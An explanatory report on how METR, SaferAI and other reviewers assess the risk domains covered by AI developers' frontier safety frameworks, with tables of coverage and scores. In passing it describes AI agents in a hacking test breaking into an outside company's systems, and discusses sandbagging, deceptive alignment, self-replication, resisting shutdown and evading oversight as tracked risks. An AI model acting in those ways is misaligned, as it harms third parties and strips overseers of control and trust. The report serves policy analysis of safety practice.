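# How outside analysts judge which risks frontier AI safety frameworks cover

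## What the frameworks are and who reviews them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI uses the name Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold for "severe" is usually high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, so most everyday chatbot faults fall well below it.

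In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give a framework two tasks. It should outline a company's risk management practices and justify the view that those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Both tasks depend on which risks the company first chooses to cover. If it leaves a risk out, its framework normally won't set a threshold for that risk or require the company to test for it.

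### From a risk domain to a safeguard

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The company picks a risk domain, a class of harm it handles as one unit. It works out a threat model, a causal path from something an AI model can do to a specific harm. It uses the threat model to define a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Then it tests its models against the threshold and acts on the result.

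In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI has worked from a threat model to capability thresholds and then to required safeguards. The threat model starts from the bottlenecks that hold attackers back today. A model that removed them could multiply the volume of attacks and upset the balance between attack and defence, and a still stronger one might let a single actor break into military or industrial systems. A model meets the "High" threshold if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It meets the "Critical" threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before outside release, along with tighter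 security around the model itself. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, a model named Astra did so well in early tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives fuller evidence from benchmarks and from experts, who watched the model discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into an attack that took over the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber abuse, Astra refused 91.5%,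 against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the monitors running on all outside use in which the model had tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The framework's written rule was to halt, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes only a partial halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they met the new security standard. The framework plainly affected what OpenAI did, but it is harder to judge from outside how closely the company followed the framework's wording.

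### How the frameworks spread

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI followed in December.

Sixteen companies committed to the practice by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could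 not mitigate. According to the British announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), governments at the summit said that a model able "to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or by copying itself, could pose severe risks.

Four more companies joined later, making twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index also shows that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, never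 signed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) to publish a full framework.

Reviewers have to choose which document to read and which version, because companies revise their frameworks and some keep more than one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of these are numbered 3.0 or higher and date from February 2026 or later. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced after their assessment closed. Some companies now also keep a separate document for regulators, because laws such as California's, in force since January 2026, require large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework of this kind in May and kept the Preparedness Framework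 as the foundation of its approach.

### The usual domains

Four domains recur across the frameworks, though hardly any two companies draw the borders in the same place.

The risk area that companies usually call CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The typical worry is that a model could help someone with only basic training make a weapon that only an expert could make today. Some companies track only part of this area. OpenAI sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and G42 sets them only for biological threats. Cyber offence is the use of models to find flaws in software, write exploits or run attacks, particularly against critical infrastructure.

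Harmful manipulation is less familiar as a severe risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

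Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Automated AI research is usually classed as part of this risk, because a model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up progress until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them. One of OpenAI's markers for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But companies categorize automated AI research differently. Microsoft puts it under "advanced autonomy", while Google DeepMind gives machine learning research its own category and describes the danger partly as misuse.

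### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help, while misalignment is a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Frameworks mostly treat CBRN and manipulation as misuse risks. Cyber offence can be either, and OpenAI prepared for both with Astra. A criminal might use the model to attack a hospital, for example, or the model might break into a system that nobody had asked it to touch. OpenAI says such a break-in had already happened earlier in 2026, when AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

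Misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself need different safeguards. Refusing harmful requests and watching for suspicious accounts protect against bad users, but they do little when the user is honest and the model oversteps. For that, a company needs to isolate the model, monitor its actions and train it better. So a framework can cover cyber attacks by people thoroughly and cyber attacks by models hardly at all, and a table that lists both under "cyber" would not show the difference.

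Loss of control and misalignment are also easy to confuse. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but there are others. For example, OpenAI's category for models that copy themselves, gather resources and resist shutdown includes models that do all this because someone told them to.

### Four degrees of coverage

When a reviewer writes that a framework "covers" a risk, the word can mean any of four things. The company may have named the domain. It may have set a capability threshold for it. It may test its models for the ability in question. Or it may have tied the result to safeguards, so that crossing the line obliges it to act. Cybersecurity at OpenAI has all four, but plenty of domains have only some of them:

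- **Named only.** OpenAI separates Tracked Categories, which have formal thresholds, from Research Categories, which it is still studying. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a Research Category. The framework names and describes them, and sets no High or Critical level.
- **Tested without a threshold.** In version 2.2 of its policy Anthropic promised to test for "Cyber Operations" but wrote that the exact threshold was not yet clear, as METR notes.
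- **A threshold and a test, weakly tied to action.** xAI addresses loss of control partly through a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and its condition for release was that a model lie less than half the time. The Future of Life Institute objected in 2026 that no procedure at xAI connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.
- **Tied to some safeguards and not to others.** At the High level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's table requires tighter security controls. Only the High level for cybersecurity also lists safeguards against misalignment.

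Much of the apparent disagreement among reviewers arises because they count different degrees of coverage. In its table of the threats each policy covers, METR lists only the three Tracked Categories for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest mark for classifying known risks, partly because it had divided autonomy into narrower risks, such as self-replication and "sandbagging" (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test). They call these risks "tracked", although OpenAI puts all of them under Research. METR does not apply one standard throughout, because its table includes Anthropic's cyber operations, which had no threshold, like OpenAI's Research risks.

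### The reviewers

METR compares the twelve policies without grading them. It sets passages side by side and records which elements each policy contains, and it warns in its index that listing a document is not an endorsement. METR itself introduced the concept of these frameworks and offers to help companies that want to write one. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also published descriptive comparisons.

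Others score, and for that they need a standard of what a good framework would contain. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management and the employer of Stelling and colleagues, takes its standard from older hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its researchers marked all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%. They read the frameworks and nothing else, on the grounds that a framework is a standing commitment while a report on one model may describe something the company did once. (SaferAI also contributed to the writing of G42's framework, a fact the paper discloses.)

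The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades, and each expert decided how to weigh the evidence. The index grades a company's framework separately from its risk assessment, which covers the tests the company has run on its current models. The risk assessment grades therefore help show whether a company tests for a danger, while SaferAI, which reads documents, can show only whether the company promises to. The framework grades are closer to SaferAI's work and not wholly independent of it, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading.

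AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on their overall safety practices and last updated its site in September 2025. Academic reviewers have mostly developed criteria for judging frameworks or studied particular gaps in them. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F, and Titus suggested nine criteria, but neither paper graded an actual framework. Research centres such as GovAI have also written close readings of a single company's policy.

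Reviewers can rank the same two companies in opposite order if they read different documents. Stelling and colleagues place Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They add that the other assessments also give credit for published research and for reports on individual models.

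## METR's comparison of the threats each policy covers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR has revised several times, identifies the parts that recur in companies' published policies, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, and quotes the relevant passages from each company's policy. One table shows which companies have each part, and another lists the threats in each policy. The quotations are long enough for readers to check many of the entries against the company's own words, and some turn out to be debatable.

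### From three policies to twelve

When METR published the first edition in August 2024, it found detailed policies at only three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It identified eight parts that the three documents shared, and called the first "covered threat models". All three companies covered the same four threats: help with biological weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto other servers, manages the copies and earns the money to keep them running. Because METR was looking for overlap, it left out threats that only one company covered, such as persuasion, which was a category in OpenAI's first framework.

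The March 2025 edition covered nine more companies. METR renamed the first part "capability thresholds", split the conditions for halting into one part for deployment and one for development, and added the table of threats for each company. METR now listed biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research as the most common threats, and moved autonomous replication to a second list, of threats that only some policies include. That list also included persuasion and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing its own.

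The newest edition dates from 9 December 2025, according to METR's list of posts. It covers the same twelve companies, but some had rewritten their policies in the meantime. OpenAI had dropped persuasion and its broad category for model autonomy, and had narrowed its weapons category from CBRN to biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind had replaced deceptive alignment with the broader heading of misalignment and had added harmful manipulation. The number of companies covering persuasion or manipulation therefore stayed at two.

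Coverage of autonomous replication fell more than coverage of any other threat. In August 2024, all three companies in METR's comparison covered it. In the December 2025 table, only Magic, which builds coding models, still lists it by name, although OpenAI continues to study it as a Research Category.

METR seems not to have issued an edition in 2026. Its page still carried the December text in November, so the row for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has been superseded.

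### How many policies name each threat

The totals below add up the December 2025 entries in METR's table for each threat, since METR does not total them itself. A separate count gives the number of policies from which METR quotes a threshold for that threat.

| Threat | Policies that name it | Policies with a threshold for it | Companies that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | 9 | All except Cohere |
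| Chemical weapons | 9 | 7 | All except Cohere, G42 and Magic |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6 | 4 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Cyber offence | 10 | 7 | All except Cohere and Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | 2 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | 1 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
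| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | 0 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Magic |

A few entries could be classified differently. Naver gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse, and the totals include it under both biological and chemical threats. They exclude Cohere's "malware" from cyber offence because Cohere lists it among ordinary abuses of a business product. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts as automated AI research.

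METR does not define "covered", but judging by its entries, it seems to count any threat that a company says its policy addresses. Its table of threats includes Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, though METR finds no capability thresholds in any of their policies. METR seems to have applied a stricter standard in the August 2024 edition, where it reported that each of the three companies in that edition gave examples of tests for the threats it covered, either in its policy or in its published documents about particular models.

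Cyber offence has the widest gap between naming a threat and setting a threshold for it. NVIDIA has no threshold, and Anthropic had not yet settled on one. xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, because outside tests had put its models below the level of a human professional.

Anthropic's entry also shows that the totals depend on METR's judgement. METR quoted the same passage on cyber operations in March and December, but added the threat to Anthropic's row only in December. The number of companies listed as covering cyber offence therefore rose from nine to ten without any new commitment from Anthropic. If METR had also counted OpenAI's Research Categories, the total would be seven instead of six for radiological and nuclear weapons, and two instead of one for autonomous replication.

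The same thing happened with Cohere's safeguards. METR did not list Cohere among the companies with deployment mitigations in March but did in December, although Cohere's framework was still the first published version. METR admits that it may have overlooked relevant passages, and sorting twelve differently organised documents into one table requires judgement. A change of one or two in the totals may therefore reflect a new reading of a framework rather than a change to its text.

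### Convergence and outliers

Biological weapons and cyber attacks are the threats the companies name most often. Only half of the companies name automated AI research, and a quarter name loss of control or misalignment. Coverage is similarly uneven in METR's other table, where all twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

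The quotations also show that companies with the same entry can set very different thresholds. For automated AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's first threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold well before Amazon's, yet both companies' rows list "automated AI research" or something similar.

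Companies also measure help with biological weapons against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether the model adds anything beyond other publicly available research and existing tools. Amazon's baseline can change as new tools are released, so if a rival's model already offered the same dangerous help to the public, Amazon might conclude that its own model added little.

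Companies that cover the same domain can define it differently. Meta's cyber category includes automated scams in which a model grooms victims over a long period and moves their money, while most other companies include only attacks on computer systems.

METR points out several outliers, including NVIDIA and Cohere, which emphasise "domain-specific risks" and do not focus solely on catastrophe. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyber offence and CBRN, and ties its risk categories to a model's abilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Cohere is the only company that names no weapons risk. Its row lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. METR explains in a footnote that Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers.

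METR also singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure measures how often the model complies with a dangerous request, whereas most other companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. Meta, unusually, does not treat automated AI research as a separate threat. It promises only to consider it when testing for other dangers, because a model that could do AI research might be used to strengthen its own abilities.

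### How much the agreement proves

The twelve companies' agreement on a list of risks is weaker evidence for that list than it would be if each had worked independently. Companies that wrote policies later could read the first three, many had signed the same commitments in Seoul, and METR offered to help companies with the writing. A risk overlooked in the early policies could easily be missing from the later ones too.

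METR's table cannot reveal a danger that all twelve companies missed, because METR's method starts from what the companies wrote. The table also has no heading for how a company finds its risks. The first of its nine parts covers thresholds, which a company sets after choosing its domains, so a company that searched widely for risks would get the same entry as one that copied a competitor's list.

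An entry also doesn't show how seriously a company takes the risk. xAI's row lists loss of control in both 2025 editions. In the draft that METR quoted in March, xAI conceded that its plans for testing and reducing this risk were "not yet fully developed". By December the company had adopted the honesty benchmark and a pass mark for it, but the entry was the same. Google DeepMind's entries for misalignment and harmful manipulation look as firm as its entry for cyber offence, although the company calls its approach to misalignment and its manipulation threshold "exploratory". Scored assessments such as SaferAI's are meant to capture these differences.

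METR calls the comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says that it does not represent METR's recommendations. The December edition also places passages from European and Californian rules alongside passages from the companies' policies, and METR cautions that a gap between the two does not necessarily mean a company has broken the rules. In its index, METR disclaims endorsement and says it hopes that easy access to the documents will encourage people to compare and criticise them. METR judges substance in separate work, such as its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

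### Surveys by the UK institute and the Frontier Model Forum

The other two descriptive surveys both give risk identification its own heading. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, divides a framework into three areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. It covers how to write an effective framework, so it leans further towards advice than METR's survey does. Because it draws on the thinking of governments and researchers as well as companies, and not only on published policies, it can also describe good practice that no company had yet adopted.

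The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, so its surveys of the frameworks largely describe its own members' work. Its *Issue Brief* of November 2024 set out a "preliminary consensus among member firms" on what a framework should contain. The Forum asked companies to identify and analyse the risks of CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. It wrote that other domains might emerge, such as increasingly autonomous systems, but that there was no broad consensus about what they should be.

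The Forum's list of two domains is shorter than METR's. Three months earlier, METR had found autonomous replication and automated AI research in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Forum cited all three policies in its brief. The two accounts are compatible because METR recorded what each company had written for itself, while the Forum recorded what its members could agree to recommend to everyone. But a list drawn up by consensus tends to contain the risks that nobody in the industry disputes, and the Forum's two domains were not the full scope of company policies even at the time.

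The Forum also referred companies to METR's comparison for examples of how to describe risk identification. Companies may therefore have modeled new policies on METR's account of existing ones, which is another reason not to treat the later agreement as independent.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) examines the rationale for concentrating on particular extreme risks and how the Forum's members decide which ones to include, a question METR does not address. The Forum describes the usual result as "a narrow subset of risks that are severe and irreversible". By that description, Cohere's concern with insecure code and NVIDIA's with discrimination look out of place in a frontier framework. METR lists both without saying what belongs in one.

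When it introduced its series of technical reports, the Frontier Model Forum saw a "growing consensus" on the frameworks' general structure but "significant variation" in how companies put them into practice. It argued that harmonising the practice would allow meaningful comparisons of companies' safety assurances. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Amazon set such different thresholds for automated AI research. Common thresholds would make METR's entries much easier to compare, though they would not add any risk that the companies had left out.

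## SaferAI's scoring of risk identification

SaferAI scored every company against a list of practices that a good framework would contain, whereas METR started from the companies' own words. Stelling and colleagues gave overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for risk identification, which covers how a company chooses and examines its risks, ran from 7% to 32%. The median was 16%, the lowest for any of the assessment's four parts.

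The paper dates from December 2025 and was revised in 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so a company's current rating may differ from its score in the paper.

### A standard from older industries

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts risk management practices from hazardous and heavily supervised industries to AI. Three of its six authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also worked on the scoring, so SaferAI's own people largely wrote the standard they applied. However, many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues.

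Under this standard, a company first works out which harms could occur and how. It then states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable signs of protection, so that a worse danger reading requires a better protection reading. Finally, it puts the safeguards in place and assigns someone other than the decision-makers to check them. Stelling and colleagues turned these steps into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

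SaferAI calls the standard aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. Airlines and reactor operators developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents. SaferAI argues that AI developers may not get the same chance, because some harms could be irreversible and models can gain abilities before anyone has safeguards ready. That is a good reason to look for risks in advance. The comparison is also harder on AI companies because they have no long record of failures from which to estimate how likely a harm is.

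### How a framework gets its marks

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 marks in total. Each criterion has a checklist, and each mark takes one of seven values. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Substantial detail earns 75%, comprehensive treatment 90%, and exemplary treatment 100%. The scale has smaller steps at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no treatment from minimal treatment required more precision.

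A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can get full marks in either of two ways, for example by running a thorough evaluation itself or by having outsiders run one.

One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the dimensions, and another gave them for governance. Two more then checked all the marks for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies. For each mark, the team published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree with a mark can see where they differ from the team. This material runs to more than 100,000 words and covers roughly 100 pages of frameworks.

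The marks show whether a framework describes a process, so a bad process can still score well. A company that sets its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time could get the same mark as one that sets them sensibly.

### From nine marks to one score

Known risks count for 40% of the risk identification score, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling for 40%. SaferAI divides each part further, and multiplying the weights at each level gives a criterion's share of the score. For example, a precisely defined method counts for 70% of the methodology score, which is 40% of risk modelling, so it makes up 11.2% of the risk identification score.

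The table works through OpenAI's score in this way. The last two columns do the same with the best mark that any company earned.

| Criterion | Share of score | OpenAI's mark | Points | Best mark, and who earned it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | 20% | 75% | 15.0 | 75%: OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 15.0 |
| Reasons for exclusions | 20% | 50% | 10.0 | 50%: OpenAI | 10.0 |
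| Internal search for unknown risks | 14% | 0% | 0.0 | 10%: Amazon, G42, NVIDIA | 1.4 |
| Outside search for unknown risks | 6% | 0% | 0.0 | 10%: Amazon | 0.6 |
| Published risk models | 16% | 25% | 4.0 | 50%: Meta, xAI | 8.0 |
| Precisely defined modelling method | 11.2% | 10% | 1.1 | 50%: Meta | 5.6 |
| Use of red-teaming findings in risk models | 2.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 10%: NVIDIA | 0.2 |
| Priority for severe and probable risks | 2.4% | 10% | 0.2 | 75%: Cohere | 1.8 |
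| Outside validation of risk models | 8% | 25% | 2.0 | 50%: Anthropic, G42, xAI | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **32%** | | **47%** |

OpenAI has the highest score for risk identification, at 32%, and 25 of those 32 points come from the two criteria on known risks. Risk identification contributes about eight points to OpenAI's overall score of 33%.

Only the first row measures which risks a framework covers. It makes up a fifth of the risk identification score and a twentieth of the overall score. If a company raised its coverage score from 25% to 75%, its overall score would rise by two and a half points. SaferAI's headline figures are therefore a poor guide to coverage, and readers interested in it need the individual marks.

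### The twelve companies' scores

The next table shows the overall score, the risk identification score and the scores for the three parts of risk identification. It lists the coverage score separately, although coverage also counts towards the score for known risks.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Coverage alone | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
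| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 50% | 38% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 75% | 63% | 0% | 18% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 25% | 18% | 0% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 75% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 13% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 25% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 25% | 18% | 7% | 14% |
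| Magic | 11% | 12% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 25% | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% |

Microsoft's overall score equals the median, but it ties with Naver and Cohere for last place in risk identification. Most of its marks come from safeguards and governance. xAI, by contrast, ties for fourth place in risk identification but comes last in risk treatment, with 5%. It has described some dangers in detail but promised very little about how it will contain them.

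Nobody does well on unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies score 0% there, and the best score is 10%.

### The peer ceiling

The 47% in the first table is the score a company would get if it matched the highest mark that any company achieved on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling and calculate it with the usual weights. For the whole assessment, the ceiling is 51%, nearly three times the median.

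On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Cohere has the lowest overall score, but it earned the top mark for giving priority to severe and probable risks, because its framework describes a clear process for assessing how likely and how serious each harm would be.

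The paper offers two explanations. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies with less capable models may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, the ceiling shows what a company can write down but is weaker evidence of what a leading developer could put into practice.

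The ceiling for risk identification is also low, at 47 out of 100. The imaginary company would lose about 15 points on known risks, 18 on unknown risks and 20 on risk modelling. OpenAI is 14 points below the ceiling, and could gain 12 of those by matching its rivals on risk modelling.

In the other dimensions the distance between the median and the ceiling varies widely:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
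|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

In governance, good provisions exist, but most AI companies have not adopted them. They could borrow from banks and airlines, which have long had risk officers and audit committees. In risk analysis, even the best provisions are weak, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure these risks properly. Risk identification has some of both problems. A company could publish its threat scenarios now, as Meta has done, but it could not copy a rival's process for discovering new kinds of risk, because no rival has a developed one.

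### Coverage of known risks

To score well on coverage, a framework must include the main risks in the research literature or adequately justify leaving them out. For chatbots, SaferAI lists these risks as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, which includes automated AI research. SaferAI also gives credit for dividing loss of control into narrower risks, such as autonomous replication or scheming, and for citing the literature or taxonomies behind the choice of risks.

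Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains. SaferAI's median score for coverage is 25%, which seems harsh compared with the entries in METR's table.

The credit for narrower risks probably helps explain why a higher mark for coverage does not always mean a longer list of dangers. Amazon names all the CBRN weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research, and got 25%. Magic got 50%, although the only CBRN weapons it names are biological. Unlike Amazon, Magic lists autonomous replication as a separate threat.

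Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four of the suggested domains, and OpenAI no longer tracks manipulation. Yet in their discussion of coverage, Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Their appendix mostly explains why. Both companies scored 75% for coverage, but the 63% and 43% are averages of that score and a separate score for explaining exclusions. OpenAI scored 50% for its explanations because it published the conditions a risk must meet before the company will track it, while Google DeepMind scored 10%.

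OpenAI made up for the missing domain by dividing autonomy risks more finely. In effect, SaferAI gave four Research Categories as much credit as a whole domain in which Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold.

Google DeepMind's 10% for exclusions is harder to understand. According to the checklist, a company can earn that mark either by justifying what it left out, or by leaving nothing out and dividing loss of control into narrower risks. The researchers credit Google DeepMind with covering all four domains and with singling out instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out steps, such as evading oversight, that would serve its own goals. This seems very close to the second route. Perhaps the researchers thought that one narrower risk was not enough. With the same 50% as OpenAI, Google DeepMind would have scored 30% for risk identification instead of 22%, and moved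 from joint fourth place to second.

### Risk modelling

Risk modelling counts twice as much as coverage. It means setting out, step by step, how an AI model's abilities could lead to a particular harm, and estimating how likely and how serious that harm is. Engineers in older industries do this systematically with diagrams such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For full marks, an AI company would need to use a method of this kind, publish a risk model for every domain with the dangerous details removed, revise these risk models when red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI model misbehave) turns up something new, and have independent experts review the results.

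Meta scored highest, with 41%. For each catastrophe it wants to prevent, its framework gives a threat scenario and the abilities that would make the scenario possible, in enough detail for Meta to test them and outsiders to dispute them. One such catastrophe is a fully automated break-in at a company that follows the best security practice. In this scenario, a model gets into the network, finds sensitive data, raises its own access rights and moves from machine to machine, all for much less than criminals would charge for the same work. The enabling ability is professional-level skill at complex hacking exercises.

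xAI came second with 31%. It breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best practice in the industry.

Other companies use parts of the method. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but does not seem to apply the formula to any scenario. Cohere rates harms from low to very high without modelling how they would happen. Anthropic expects independent experts to validate its threat models for the security of its systems, but makes no similar statement about its main risk domains. No company publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models.

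Because of these weights, Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind on risk identification, even though its mark for coverage is a third of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind lists a wider range of dangers, while Meta explains more fully how the dangers on its shorter list could come about. Both matter, but readers can't tell from a single score for risk identification which of the two a company has done well.

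Risk modelling methods are still unsettled, which makes it hard to say how many marks companies should lose for weak modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and drew on a workshop of 22 experts to set out the field's open questions. Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI co-wrote it, so SaferAI's own researchers evidently do not think that rigorous, quantitative modelling is a solved problem. Still, most of the marks here do not depend on precise probabilities. Meta and xAI have published scenarios without them, and any company could ask outside experts to check its reasoning.

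### Changes since the first ratings

SaferAI issued its first ratings in October 2024, grading six companies out of 5. Anthropic came first and xAI last with 0, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". It reserved "strong" for grades above 4, and reported in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was still far from that level.

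For those ratings, the researchers read everything a company had made public, including research papers and the system cards released with new models. They assessed red teaming as well as written plans. By July 2025 they had narrowed the assessment to safety frameworks and switched to 65 criteria scored in percentages, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

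Stelling and colleagues chose the narrower reading because they wanted to measure standing commitments and thought it was fairer. Large companies publish far more than small ones, and the depth of system cards varies even between models from the same developer. Under the new rule, Anthropic gets no credit for an open-ended form of red teaming it described in a 2022 paper.

Awkwardly, the change moved Mistral, which has never published a framework, from "very weak" to no score. A company that breaks its promise to write a framework now appears only in a footnote, which spares it the low public score a poor framework would get. Scores from the two systems are not comparable, so xAI's move from 0 out of 5 to 16% does not measure progress.

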